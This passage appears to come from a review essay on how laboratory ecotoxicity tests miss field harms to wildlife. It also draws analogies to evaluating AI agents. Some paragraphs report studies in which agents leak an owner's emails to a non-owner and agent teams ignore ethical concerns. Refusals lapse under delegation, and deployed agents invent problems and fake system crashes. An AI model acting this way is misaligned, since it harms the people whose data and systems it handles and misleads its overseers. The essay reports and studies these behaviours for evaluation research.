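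Fathead minnows were a poor choice for this purpose. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci report that they and zebrafish, both common in regulatory tests, are at least a hundred times less sensitive to the quinone than coho. A close relative of the coho could have been just as misleading. In one comparison given in *Environmental Occurrence, Influencing Factors, and Toxic Effects of 6PPD-Q*, the LC50 was 41 nanograms per litre for young coho and more than 67,000 for young Chinook salmon. Foldvik, Kryuchkov and colleagues (2022) note in *Acute Toxicity Testing of the Tire Rubber–Derived Chemical 6PPD‐quinone* that the quinone had proved toxic to four of the 11 fish species tested before their study.

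Rainbow trout, one of the species that the OECD guideline recommends, die at about 1 microgram of the quinone per litre. A laboratory that tested the quinone itself on trout would have found it very poisonous, but one that used zebrafish could have found it much less poisonous. Whether dividing the result by 100 would have protected coho depends on which fish the laboratory used.

Neither the United States nor the EU had banned 6PPD by the time of Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci's review in May 2026. The discovery has led to lawsuits, closer regulatory scrutiny and efforts to keep the chemical out of stormwater. According to *Rethinking Research Upsurge of 6PPD-Quinone*, coho are the only species so far found to have died from the quinone outside the laboratory.

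### What went wrong in each case

Four kinds of gap recur in these histories, and each chemical had more than one of them.

| Chemical | Wrong species | Unforeseen route | Unmeasured endpoint | Substance missing from the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDT and cyclodienes | – | Residues in prey | Thin eggshells | – |
| TBT | Some snails are much hardier than others | – | Imposex and sterility | – |
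| Diclofenac | Vultures of the genus *Gyps* | Carcasses of treated livestock | – | – |
| 6PPD-quinone | Coho salmon | – | – | The quinone forms only after 6PPD meets ozone |

A longer test with subtler endpoints would have helped most with TBT and DDT. It would have added little for diclofenac or the quinone, which kill sensitive animals within days or hours. Even death, the crudest endpoint, would have revealed the harm from those two if someone had tested the right substance on the right animal.

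The tyre study is the clearest case of a test that was run but gave a misleading result. Marwood and colleagues drew a conclusion about short-term risk to aquatic ecosystems from tests on three species, and the coho deaths are the kind of harm that conclusion covered. It is harder to say which gap was to blame, because nobody measured the quinone in the test water. The minnows may have survived because they are insensitive to it, because the water contained too little of it, or both.

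Diclofenac's record in people and cattle was accurate, and nobody had claimed on the basis of a bird test that vultures could eat it safely. The DDT and cyclodiene case looks similar, since Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci cite no test that had cleared those pesticides for birds of prey. TBT is an intermediate case because researchers had tested it, but a test that counts deaths can measure survival correctly without examining reproduction. Such a test misleads only if somebody reads survival as evidence of general safety.

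The distinction matters for AI agents too. If an agent sends a damaging email in real use but had no email access in the sandbox, that doesn't show that the evaluation was wrong, and the remedy is to test email. If the agent did have email in the sandbox and behaved well there, its later misconduct is reason to doubt that the sandbox predicts behavior in real use.

### Whether current procedures would do better

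Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci doubt that even today's most advanced regulatory practice would reliably predict such cases. A full assessment often uses one fish species, one invertebrate and one plant, and regulators do not routinely test vultures or coho salmon.

Their doubt seems better founded for some chemicals than for others. Regulators now ask how long a chemical persists and how strongly it accumulates in living things, so a new DDT would probably attract attention early. Standard tests now also cover growth and reproduction, so they might reveal another TBT if the test animal were a sensitive mollusc. But none of the routinely tested species would stand in for a *Gyps* vulture. Frank and Sudarshan think it plausible that India could have avoided the collapse by testing chemicals on keystone species, those an ecosystem particularly depends on, though they admit that this is easy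 to say afterwards. A regulator would have had to think of vultures before approving a drug for cattle.

Extreme differences between species may also be unusual. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci cite an experiment that tested 72 chemicals on five kinds of non-mammalian organism and a human cell line. The order of toxicity was similar in each, with some exceptions. That supports testing most chemicals on a few standard species, but such tests offer little protection against a rare exception like diclofenac.

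### Why the four cases give no failure rate

These cases are famous because the harm was severe and scientists eventually traced it. They show that serious failures can happen, but not how often, because choosing cases by their harm leaves out the tests that worked. When a laboratory test correctly identifies a dangerous chemical and the manufacturer abandons it, no wildlife dies and the case attracts little attention.

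Dividing four by the roughly 350,000 chemicals registered worldwide would be just as misleading, because it would make unpredicted harm look too rare. Most of those chemicals have had too little testing to count as successes. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci cite an estimate that data on toxicity to aquatic life exist for only 11% of the chemicals registered in the EU. They also argue that people notice chemical damage mainly when it is widespread and affects conspicuous animals, such as vultures and salmon. A chemical could wipe out an unnamed insect species without anyone knowing.

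Estimating a failure rate would require a sample of chemicals chosen without regard to how they turned out, such as all the pesticides a monitoring programme looks for in streams.

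## Whether pesticide limits set from laboratory tests protect wildlife

Monitoring programmes are a fairer test of the EU's limits than four notorious cases, because they look for many pesticides at once, including ones that nobody suspects of doing harm. Researchers from the pesticide industry conclude from the results that the limits protect wildlife, while a group from universities and public institutes concludes that they do not. They disagree partly about laboratory tests and partly about how much pesticide reaches streams and soils.

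### Cairns's objection to single-species tests

In *Are single species toxicity tests alone adequate for estimating environmental hazard?* (*Hydrobiologia*, 1983), the biologist John Cairns made an early case against relying on laboratory tests of one species. His main point was that an ecosystem has properties that no single species has. Competition, predation and nutrient cycling involve several species, so testing one species in a tank can't show how a chemical changes them.

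Supporters of the tests answered that if regulators set the limit by the most sensitive species, every other species would be safe too. Cairns replied that laboratories could probably keep deaths among unexposed controls low enough for a valid test in fewer than 1% of freshwater species. The most sensitive species tested is therefore unlikely to be the most sensitive in the river.

Supporters also pointed out that no ecological disaster had followed from carefully conducted tests. Cairns thought this showed very little, because hardly anyone had done the field studies that would reveal harm less obvious than a river full of dead fish, such as fish spawning less successfully each year.

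However, he conceded that single-species tests "have proven remarkably effective" at estimating how whole ecosystems respond, despite their theoretical weaknesses. He also thought they might be vastly overprotective. Several species in an ecosystem often do the same job, so the loss of one may change little. Mud and plants, which the test tank lacks, can also trap a chemical or help break it down.

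Cairns wanted scientists to keep using the tests while also developing tests on communities of species and checking laboratory predictions in the field. He complained that nobody had good evidence of how reliable the predictions were, but he did not claim that they were usually wrong.

### Errors in exposure and errors in effect

EU assessors compare a predicted concentration with the regulatory acceptable concentration (RAC), and either number can be wrong. Suppose the RAC for an insecticide is 0.04 micrograms per litre and a model predicts 0.01 in a nearby stream. If the stream turns out to contain 0.1, the assessors have underestimated exposure. The toxicity test may still have been accurate, and insects may die as its results would suggest.

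Now suppose the stream contains only 0.02 micrograms per litre, which is below the RAC, and the insecticide still wipes out the mayflies. The error is then in the predicted effect, because the RAC was too high. Such harm would be evidence that the laboratory test and its divisor did not allow enough for field conditions.

Cairns reproduced two diagrams that make a similar distinction. In one, the expected and harmful concentrations are far apart in the laboratory but close together in a real river, because the river contains more of the chemical than expected and makes it more toxic. In the other, the river contains less of the chemical than expected and makes it less toxic, so the real margin of safety is wider than it looked in the laboratory.

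In the email example for AI agents, a tester can likewise misjudge either what an agent will have access to in use or what it does with that access.

### How often measured concentrations are too high

*The European regulatory system for plant protection products*, by Schriever, Jene and colleagues (2025), presents the industry's case. Six of its seven authors work for the pesticide makers BASF, Syngenta or Bayer. The seventh works for IVA, a German agrochemical industry association that funded the paper. The 2026 reply, by Schäfer and colleagues, has 12 authors, who work at universities and research institutes in Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, the Netherlands and the UK, and had some EU funding. Several of them had written the earlier papers that the industry group criticised, so both sides had a stake in the dispute.

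Much of the argument is about one survey of small German streams, which Liess, Liebmann and colleagues (2021) reported in *Pesticides are the dominant stressors for vulnerable insects in lowland streams*. According to a later reanalysis by Nguyen, Schreiner and Schäfer, *Robustness of pesticide and other environmental stressors as key drivers*, the team sampled 101 streams in 2018 and 2019, between April and July, when farmers do most of their spraying. (Other papers on the survey count 124 stream sections.) They took water every three weeks in ordinary weather and again after heavy rain, and tested 840 samples for 76 pesticides. Liess and colleagues concluded that concentrations exceeded regulatory limits in most of the agricultural streams.

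Schriever and colleagues counted samples instead of streams. Of the 20 pesticides that exceeded their RACs most often, 15 did so in fewer than 6% of samples. The insecticide thiacloprid had the highest rate, at 34.4%. For thiacloprid and five others, the survey had used lower RACs than those set when the products were authorised. With the original RACs, only three of the 20 pesticides exceeded their limits in more than 6% of samples.

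Schäfer and colleagues defend the lower RACs. They say the figures were up to date and came from the responsible German authority, and that regulators revise a RAC as they learn more about a substance. This seems a good answer to whether the streams were safe. It also means some of the original limits, which rested largely on manufacturers' data, allowed more pesticide than assessors would accept today.

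#### Farmyards, wastewater and other sources

Schriever and colleagues also dispute where the pesticides came from. The EU's exposure models cover only spray drift, runoff and drainage from fields where farmers have followed the instructions. They leave out spills, rinsing water from farmyards, sewage, and pesticides used outside farming. The industry group cites an estimate that attributes 40% of the pesticide entering surface water to farmyards and another 22% to shortcuts in the water's path. In a related study of 44 of the German streams, 32 had clear or likely signs of wastewater, such as caffeine and artificial sweeteners. Stricter limits on spraying would do little to reduce pollution from spills and farmyard rinsing.

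Schäfer and colleagues accept that these sources lie outside the assessment and that reliable data on them are scarce. They doubt that these sources explain most of the problem, because only a minority of pesticides have substantial uses outside farming and they assume that few farmers break the rules. They also argue that insects are exposed to all the pesticide in the water, whatever its source. The two papers are closer on this point than their titles suggest. The reply attributes the failure to add up all the sources more to a lack of coordination between several EU laws than to a fault in the pesticide assessment.

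#### What the 5–45% figure measures

The exposure models are designed to cover 90% of real situations, so measured concentrations should exceed the predictions in no more than 10% of cases. According to Schäfer and colleagues, measured concentrations in surveys exceed predictions or regulatory thresholds in 5–45% of cases.

The figure comes from *How pesticide exposure and effects match with the intention of European pesticide regulation*, a review by some of the same scientists (Schäfer, Filser and colleagues). It covers 11 studies and uses several measures of how often pesticides exceeded their limits. The estimated average was 13% of detected concentrations, not far above the target, but 73% of sites.

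Both averages can be true because a site counts if even one of its measurements is too high. If each detected concentration independently has a 13% chance of being too high, a stream with ten detections has a 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%, chance of having at least one that is too high. The site figure shows that the problem is widespread, but it doesn't show that the models are usually wrong.

The 13% figure excludes measurements in which the laboratory detected nothing, so the share of all measurements would be smaller. It also combines measurements that exceeded model predictions with those that exceeded either of two kinds of legal threshold, one of which is stricter than the RAC. However, an average can obscure pesticides with much higher rates, such as thiacloprid.

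#### The quarrel over a Belgian study

The industry group's best evidence for the exposure models is *Comparison of measured and predicted herbicide concentrations in surface water catchments*, by Hörold-Willkomm, Herrmann and colleagues (2024). Bayer holds the copyright, and Robin Sur co-wrote both this study and the industry paper. The team measured 12 herbicides and one breakdown product daily in two Belgian catchments, for 3.5 years in one and 2.5 years in the other.

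In the first catchment, which was small and highly vulnerable to pollution, concentrations of six of the 13 compounds never exceeded the predictions. Five compounds exceeded theirs on one or two days, and the remaining two on 9–27 days. In the larger catchment, only one compound exceeded its prediction, on two days. The paper reports a level of protection of 97–100%, meaning that concentrations exceeded predictions on no more than 3% of days.

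Schäfer and colleagues object that year-round daily sampling includes many months when nobody sprays and the water often contains too little herbicide to detect. Those days lower the exceedance rate without showing how often limits are exceeded during the spraying season. The objection is fair, but a rough calculation suggests it doesn't overturn the result. If the spraying season lasts three months a year, 3.5 years contain about 320 days in season. Even if all 27 exceedances of the worst compound fell on those days, the rate would be about 8%, still below 10%. A bigger weakness is that the study covers only two catchments and no insecticides, the pesticides most likely to kill stream insects.

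#### An independent check of the models

In *Confronting pesticide exposure predictions from different models to observations*, Scharlach, Boström and colleagues, from universities in Germany and Sweden, ran the EU's exposure models themselves. They compared the predictions for 36 pesticides with samples that Liess's team had taken after rain. Like the tiers of the wider assessment, the models range from a crude worst case (Step 1) to more realistic calculations. For each pesticide, they used the maximum measured value and the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of the measurements exceed.

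| Model | Prediction below the 90th percentile | Prediction more than 10 times the 90th percentile | Prediction below the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Step 2 | 0 of 36 | 27 of 36 | 4 of 36 |
| Step 3 | 1 of 36 | 25 of 36 | 7 of 36 |

The models are meant to cover 90% of situations, and even Step 3 failed that standard for only one pesticide. This supports the industry group, and the data come from the same streams that its critics rely on. But Step 3 predictions had no significant correlation with the 90th-percentile measurements, so they did not show which pesticides would reach high levels. They were also too low for the highest peaks of seven pesticides, and a brief peak can kill an insect.

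The test may also make the models look slightly more accurate than they are, because it left out Step 4, in which assessors can lower a prediction to allow for measures such as unsprayed strips. If a product passed only because of such a measure, its official prediction would have been lower than the one tested, and the concentration in a stream could exceed it more easily.

#### Pesticides that regulators have since withdrawn

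Schriever and colleagues cite a large study which found that a few "legacy" chemicals cause most of the risk from mixtures in European surface water. Schäfer and colleagues found that the study used measurements from 2001–2015 but classified each pesticide by its legal status in 2022. Of the 102 pesticides it labelled as legacy substances, 92 had been legal for at least part of the measurement period. Concentrations exceed thresholds in 25% of the combinations of site and year when the legacy substances are included, and in 7% when they are left out.

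The 7% is the better guide to pesticides still on the market. But a measure of how well regulators predict harm before approval should include the withdrawn pesticides, because regulators once approved them too. Leaving them out would make those predictions look more accurate than they were.

### Harm at concentrations that should be safe

To show that a RAC is wrong, researchers need to find harm at or below it, which these exceedances don't show. The review by Schäfer and colleagues collects 51 results from ten earlier syntheses. Each result covers one kind of pesticide and one group of organisms. Thirty-nine pointed to harm, seven to no effect and five to a benefit. The 17 statistically significant results all pointed to harm.

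The review asked whether pesticides do harm at realistic concentrations, some of which are above the RAC, so 39 in 51 is not a failure rate for the limits. EU rules also permit temporary effects on insects inside a treated field. Most of the results include pesticides that are no longer legal in the EU. Only seven cover current pesticides alone. All seven pointed to harm, and four were significant, for microorganisms and land invertebrates. The review is strong evidence that pesticides harm non-target species, but weaker evidence on whether the limits are set at the right level.

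#### Invertebrates in three regions

In *Pesticides reduce regional biodiversity of stream invertebrates*, Beketov and colleagues (2013) studied streams in Germany, France and southern Australia. They measured regional richness, the number of different invertebrate species or families across a region's streams. A fall in regional richness means that a species has disappeared from nearby valleys as well as from a single stream. Pesticides significantly reduced regional richness in both Europe and Australia, by up to 42% of the recorded species or families. In Europe, the losses occurred at concentrations considered protective under the law.

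If pesticides caused those losses, the European limits were too high. But the researchers compared existing streams rather than adding pesticide to some at random, so other differences between the streams could have caused the losses. Streams with more pesticide tend to run through more intensively farmed land, where they may also carry more fertiliser and have straighter, muddier channels.

#### The German streams

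Liess and colleagues tried to deal with this problem by measuring other possible causes alongside pesticides. For each sample, they divided the concentration of a pesticide by its LC50 for either *Daphnia* or a midge, which gives a number called a toxic unit. If the LC50 is 4 micrograms per litre and the stream contains 0.004, the toxic unit is 0.001. Their main analysis used the highest toxic unit at each stream, usually from a single pesticide.

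They then counted invertebrates in June and calculated an index called SPEAR, based on the share of animals that are especially vulnerable to pesticides. A species counts as vulnerable if, for example, it is sensitive to pesticides, breeds slowly and recolonises poorly. Streams with higher toxic units had fewer vulnerable animals, and pesticides explained this better than any other factor analysed. The team concluded that pesticides were the dominant cause and that existing limits did not protect the invertebrates.

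Schriever and colleagues object that wastewater, road runoff and the condition of the streams could account for some of the effect. They point to a companion study of the same streams in which chemicals from street runoff produced most of the responses in laboratory tests on water samples. Schäfer and colleagues answer that those tests used mammalian genes, which react to different chemicals than those that harm insects. They add that the original analysis included the physical state of the streams, metals and urban pollutants, and that the pollutants were absent from several of the best-fitting models.

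Another objection is that SPEAR is designed to respond to pesticides, so a link between the two is unsurprising. Hommen, Claßen and colleagues instead analysed the whole invertebrate community in *Is Agricultural Pesticide Pressure of Prime Relevance for the Composition of Macroinvertebrate Communities in Small Agricultural Streams?* IVA paid for this work too, and Schriever was a co-author. Pesticides explained only 1.3% of the variation between communities at agricultural sites, which was not significant. Oxygen, stream bed quality, acidity and flow speed all mattered more.

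The 1.3% is less damaging than it seems, because the eight best factors together explained only 12% of the variation in the full list of species. A community contains many animals that tolerate pesticides, and changes in their numbers can hide the loss of a few vulnerable ones. Still, Hommen and colleagues are right that the choice of index affects the answer. When Liess's team used the share of mayflies, stoneflies and caddisflies instead of SPEAR, the physical condition of the stream was the best explanation.

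Nguyen and colleagues had trouble reproducing the original analysis. Liess's team had used 13 of the 18 variables they described, without saying which, and had allowed for 78 interactions between them, a large number for a study of 101 streams. After consulting Liess's team, Nguyen and colleagues tried several statistical methods and ways of calculating toxicity. Pesticides remained an important factor in every analysis, but farmland, nutrients and damage to the stream's natural shape had stronger effects than the original paper reported, and no single factor dominated.

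The reanalysis by Schäfer and Schreiner seems the most reasonable reading of the survey so far, although neither is an outsider. Schäfer led the reply to the industry paper, and Schreiner worked on the original study. The reanalysis supports the claim that pesticides harm vulnerable stream insects, but weakens the original title's claim that pesticides are the main cause. It cannot show how many insects would return if only the pesticides disappeared.

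In the reanalysis of the survey, the toxic units explained about a third of the variation in SPEAR (33–36%, depending on the method). Every toxic unit depends on a laboratory result for *Daphnia* or a midge, so tests on two easily kept species helped to predict which streams had lost other species in the wild, even if the legal limits drawn from such tests may have been too high.

### Comparisons with outdoor experiments

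Researchers can check a laboratory limit more directly by applying a known amount of pesticide outdoors, often in a mesocosm, which is an enclosed pond, stream or plot with many species. They can leave some mesocosms untreated for comparison, so they don't have to separate the pesticide's effects from the effects of other differences between farms.

Schriever and colleagues cite four papers, published between 2005 and 2019, that compared laboratory results for aquatic species with mesocosm experiments. They report that these comparisons confirmed the EU's approach is protective. They also cite an analysis which found that limits based on fish data usually protect the aquatic stages of amphibians, so regulators don't need to test tadpoles as well. In these cases, harm to a community began at concentrations no lower than the limits calculated by dividing the laboratory results.

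The industry group acknowledges one clear weakness in the standard set of test species. *Daphnia* is insensitive to neonicotinoids, a widely used group of insecticides, so a limit based on *Daphnia* alone would be far too high to protect many insects. For about 20 years the EU has therefore required tests on another species, such as a midge larva, before approving an insecticide. The group regards this as a sign that the system corrects itself, but regulators still had to discover the gap in species coverage before they could close it.

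On land, the industry group relies on Christl and colleagues' 2016 comparison of laboratory and field studies of earthworms, which found the EU's first-tier assessment sufficiently protective. Schäfer and colleagues reply that nearly all the field studies took place on grassland. Grassland soil contains more organic matter than most ploughed soil, and organic matter binds pesticides and keeps them away from worms. Intensively farmed fields also receive more pesticide than grassland.

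Two other findings about earthworms don't settle the question either. Fields with little or no pesticide have more earthworms than conventional fields, but farms with such fields may also plough less or use more manure. In a survey of 188 European wheat fields, 46% had residues that put earthworms and other soil animals at high risk, but that risk was calculated from concentrations in the soil using the same kind of laboratory data whose reliability is in question.

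The outdoor experiments also leave out some sources of pollution, since a pond in an authorisation study usually receives one product and has no polluted stream flowing into it. Schäfer and colleagues argue that even experiments with many species poorly reflect indirect effects such as the loss of prey.

### Whether field conditions change harm enough to matter

The argument that isolated tests miss side effects counts against pesticide limits only if field conditions increase harm by more than the divisor used to set those limits allows. Surveys of pesticide concentrations can't show this, however many streams exceed a limit, because they mostly reveal errors in estimates of exposure. Spills and sewage are good reasons to protect streams better, but they don't show that animals are more sensitive to a pesticide in a stream than in a tank.

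The evidence on effects is more mixed than either side concludes. Mesocosm experiments suggest that, for one pesticide at a time, limits set by dividing laboratory results by a safety factor usually protect aquatic communities. Stream surveys suggest that vulnerable insects decline at concentrations within legal limits. Both findings could be right, because real streams often have several pesticides along with fertiliser, low oxygen and a damaged bed, a combination that most experimental ponds lack.

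On this evidence, field conditions probably increase harm enough to matter for some stream insects. The evidence does not support the general claim that laboratory tests underestimate harm. Nobody has yet measured how often limits fail across a representative set of pesticides, although Cairns called for that measurement in 1983.

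## Interactions that an isolated test leaves out

If insects decline in a stream where pesticide levels are legal, the cause may be something the laboratory tank lacked, such as other species, a second pesticide, a heatwave or more time. Ecologists have tested each of these experimentally. Each may have a counterpart for AI agents, although the evidence for some of these counterparts comes mostly from a single two-week trial.

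### Indirect effects

A chemical has an indirect effect when it affects one species by changing another. *Community ecotoxicology*, a textbook chapter by Kraak and Roessink, cites an estimate that most effects on whole communities are indirect.

One example comes from experimental ditches treated with the insecticide lambda-cyhalothrin. The ditches contained *Daphnia* and the phantom midge *Chaoborus*, which eats *Daphnia* and is more sensitive to the insecticide. A low concentration harmed the midges but few *Daphnia*, so *Daphnia* numbers rose. At a middle concentration, deaths from poisoning roughly cancelled out the benefit of having fewer predators. At a high concentration, poisoning outweighed that benefit and *Daphnia* declined, so a graph of *Daphnia* numbers against concentration forms an arch.

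A standard *Daphnia* test would show only the decline, because the tank has no predators for the insecticide to remove. Even if the test correctly predicted how many *Daphnia* the insecticide poisons, it would not show whether the population in a ditch will rise or fall. Counting only *Daphnia* in the ditch would also be misleading, because at the middle concentration their numbers look normal even though many of their predators are gone.

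Effects can also spread through soil and water. Schäfer and colleagues describe a case in which a herbicide removed the plants on a slope beside a lake. The slope eroded, and old pesticides stored in its soil washed into the water.

A change made by an AI agent can likewise spread through linked records, automatic rules or people. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed this in a live trial, reported in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave six agents email accounts, long-term memory, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks interacting with the agents, often trying to make them fail.

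One researcher asked an agent, Ash, to keep a secret, then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email setup, and did so after she confirmed twice. The reset cut off Ash's access to its mail, and Ash's owner had to reinstall the software, but the secret was still in the online mailbox. The next day Ash wrote about the episode on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials.

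The later events depended on a live network and other people's agents, so a closed sandbox could not have produced them. But this happened once, after a researcher had pushed for it, so it doesn't show how often such chains occur.

Agents can also affect each other through shared machines. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the computing system that the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses to train and test agents. Some infrastructure failures there came from ordinary commands and mistakes, and such damage can disrupt other tasks on the same infrastructure. SABench's higher rates of unauthorised writes among linked records are consistent with this, but the benchmark doesn't measure the effects of those writes.

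### Mixtures of chemicals

EU assessors consider mixtures when one product contains several pesticides. According to Schäfer and colleagues, the assessors don't consider mixtures that form when farmers use different products. Each pesticide in such a mixture can therefore be below its own limit while the combined toxicity is higher than assessors would accept from any one of them.

The standard way to estimate combined toxicity is concentration addition, which adds up the toxic units of all the substances:

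total toxic units = *c*₁/EC50₁ + *c*₂/EC50₂ + *c*₃/EC50₃ + …

Here *c* is the concentration of each substance in the water, and each EC50 comes from a test of that substance alone. If the total is 1, the model predicts that the mixture will affect half the animals. *Hypothesis‐Driven Research on Multiple Stressors* explains that the model is meant for substances that act on the body in similar ways.

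Suppose a stream contains three similar insecticides, and assessors have set each limit by dividing the EC50 by 100. All concentrations are in micrograms per litre:

| Insecticide | EC50 | Limit | In the stream | Share of limit | Toxic units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 75% | 0.0075 |
| B | 10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 60% | 0.0060 |
| C | 40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 50% | 0.0050 |
| Total | | | | 185% | 0.0185 |

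Each insecticide passes on its own, but together they are as toxic as any one of them would be at 1.85 times its limit. The total is still far below 1, the level at which half the animals would be expected to be affected. But the mixture has used up some of the safety margin meant to cover other differences between laboratory and field.

Toxicologists often use effect addition to predict the combined effect of substances that act in different ways. If one pesticide alone kills 20% of the animals and another alone kills 10%, the second should kill a tenth of the 80% that survive the first, for a total of 28%. Toxicologists call a mixture synergistic if it does more harm than such models predict.

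### Experiments with teams of agents

A group of agents that each passed a test alone and now work on the same system is the counterpart of a mixture. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams that used the same model. Ten tasks asked for a business proposal, such as a plan to raise a regional bank's profits. The researchers based these on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. The other two asked for software.

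A language model graded the proposals for business value and for ethics, using principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. On a seven-point ethics scale, single agents running Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher than teams. This was partly because single agents refused more often, but a gap of 2.27 points remained after the researchers removed refusals. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also scored single agents higher on ethics.

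The agents' messages suggest an explanation. A manager divided the work, and an agent responsible only for financial projections rarely considered whether the whole plan was ethical. When some agents raised concerns by email, others ignored them and then left them out of later messages. A refusal that would end the task for an agent working alone therefore doesn't necessarily stop a team.

The gap depended on the model and the task. With Claude Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared on the proposals and one software task but stayed the same size on the other software task. The researchers found no consistent gap for two GPT models, one of which had trouble following the instructions for working in a team.

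Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Aligning AI Teams* with newer Claude models, in teams of one manager and eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set the goals of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one $500.

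No program could meet both the cost goal and the goal of catching 95% of sepsis cases. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to $1,445 even if the program treats nobody else. The agents therefore had to choose between saving money and catching cases. The researchers ran each setup about 30 times and compared the share of cases caught.

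Programs written by teams of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, caught a share about 59 percentage points lower than programs written by a single copy. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On a second task, recommending news articles while limiting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12–17 points. A tester could not have predicted a team's behaviour from the model's general ability or from its teams' results on the other task.

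To find out why the teams did worse on sepsis, the researchers had a language model check the agents' records to see whether any agent had tried the finished program on real data, noticed that the program was missing patients, and attempted a fix. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did each of these less often than single agents did. Across the models, differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The programmers could all do their own parts properly without any of them taking responsibility for the whole program.

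These results are good evidence that testing agents one at a time can miss problems, but they have limits. Safety was one of the stated goals in the sepsis task, so the increase in missed patients was only partly a side effect and partly a different trade-off between goals. All the models in the second study came from one company. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) also finds that models that refuse harmful requests when tested alone can fail to refuse them when one agent delegates work to another, but harmful requests are closer to misuse than to side effects.

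The pesticides in a mixture may come from farmers who have never met. Agents with different owners that happen to use the same system would therefore be a closer counterpart than a team with one manager and one task. The live trial included a partial example. A researcher who didn't own the agents told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with a comment and a question. They continued for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and designed a coordination protocol that nobody had requested. The exchange cost little, but neither agent could have got into it alone.

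Concentration addition predicts the toxicity of a mixture of similar pesticides by adding up the known contribution of each substance. There is no equivalent method for agents. In the sepsis task, the agents missed patients because of how they divided the work, so adding up scores from single-agent tests would not have predicted the misses.

### Heat, hunger and other stressors

Outside the laboratory, animals may also face heat, hunger, disease or lack of oxygen. In *Predicting the synergy of multiple stress effects*, Liess, Foit and colleagues (2016) collected 23 pairs of experiments in which researchers had tested a toxic substance with and without another stressor. The pairs covered 10 kinds of aquatic animal, four insecticides and one metal. The stressors included food shortage, competition, ultraviolet light and chemical signs of a predator.

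The extra stress lowered the LC50 up to 10-fold and the LC10, the concentration that kills a tenth of the animals, up to 100-fold. Even stress that caused no measurable deaths by itself could make animals considerably more sensitive to the toxic substance.

To explain this, the paper proposes that each animal has a limited capacity for stress of every kind, measured from 0 to 1. The model scores each stressor on this scale and adds the scores. An animal dies if the total exceeds its capacity. In the paper's example, one stressor scores 0.2 and the toxic substance scores 0.25, which on the fitted curve would kill about 5% and 10% of the animals separately. Together they score 0.45, which kills about 40%, whereas effect addition would predict about 14%. Most animals have a capacity near the middle of the scale, so a moderate total kills many more of them than a low one.

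The factors of 10 and 100 are the highest values found, not typical ones. Liess and colleagues also left out cases in which recovery had substantially reduced the harm. Their model explained less than half of the variation in how far the LC50 and LC10 fell.

Shahid, Siddique and Liess (2024), in *Predicting the Combined Effects of Multiple Stressors and Stress Adaptation*, tested the idea on freshwater shrimps from 12 German streams. They exposed the animals to the insecticide clothianidin at three temperatures, with and without a fungicide. The table shows the insecticide's EC50, the concentration in micrograms per litre at which half the animals stopped moving within 48 hours.

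| Conditions | Shrimps from cleaner streams | Shrimps from farmland streams |
|---|---|---|
| 16°C, no fungicide | 67 | 145 |
| 22°C, no fungicide | 38 | 51 |
| 22°C, with fungicide | 25 | 36 |

Heat and fungicide together made the shrimps from cleaner streams 2.7 times as sensitive, and those from farmland streams four times as sensitive. The farmland shrimps had probably adapted to pesticides, but they lost most of that advantage in warm water. A laboratory that tested them only at 16°C would have judged them much hardier than they are in a warm spring. Shahid and colleagues also cite studies in which a second stressor made little difference or reduced the harm.

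Crowding can also affect toxicity. According to *Daphnia magna's sense of competition*, lead had no effect on reproduction at 236 micrograms per litre when *Daphnia* lived alone, but the level with no effect was only 25 micrograms per litre when they lived together.

For agents, comparable stressors might include outages, out-of-date records and users in a hurry. In the live trial, a researcher who had no right to the owner's mail told an agent that time was running out, and the agent gave him a list of 124 emails. When he asked for more, it sent the full text of nine emails that had nothing to do with him. The effect of urgency is unknown, because he had also accused the agent of breaching his privacy and nobody repeated the request calmly.

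*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, cites a study of deployed agents under constraints they couldn't satisfy. The agents invented outside problems and faked system crashes, and giving them accurate information partway through did not stop them. This suggests that difficult conditions can change an agent's behaviour, but it doesn't show that they multiply side effects as heat multiplied the insecticide's toxicity. Evaluators could test for such an interaction by copying the design of the shrimp experiment, running the same office tasks with current or stale records and with relaxed or hurried users, then counting the unauthorised writes in each combination.

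### Repeated and delayed effects

A two-day or four-day test ends before some kinds of harm appear. In a mosquito experiment described in *Biotic interactions govern genetic adaptation to toxicants*, the insecticide chlorpyrifos didn't reduce the average density of larvae. But the average number of adults fell 18%, from 26.6 to 21.7, partly because of delayed effects on development.

Competitors can also prolong the harm. *Interspecific competition delays recovery of Daphnia spp. populations from pesticide stress* compares the number of sensitive water fleas two weeks after exposure to an insecticide with the number of hardier relatives four weeks later. At the two lower concentrations, containers with fewer sensitive animals at the first count tended to have more of the hardier ones at the second, a pattern that did not appear in containers without insecticide. The competitors probably took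 over while the sensitive animals were scarce.

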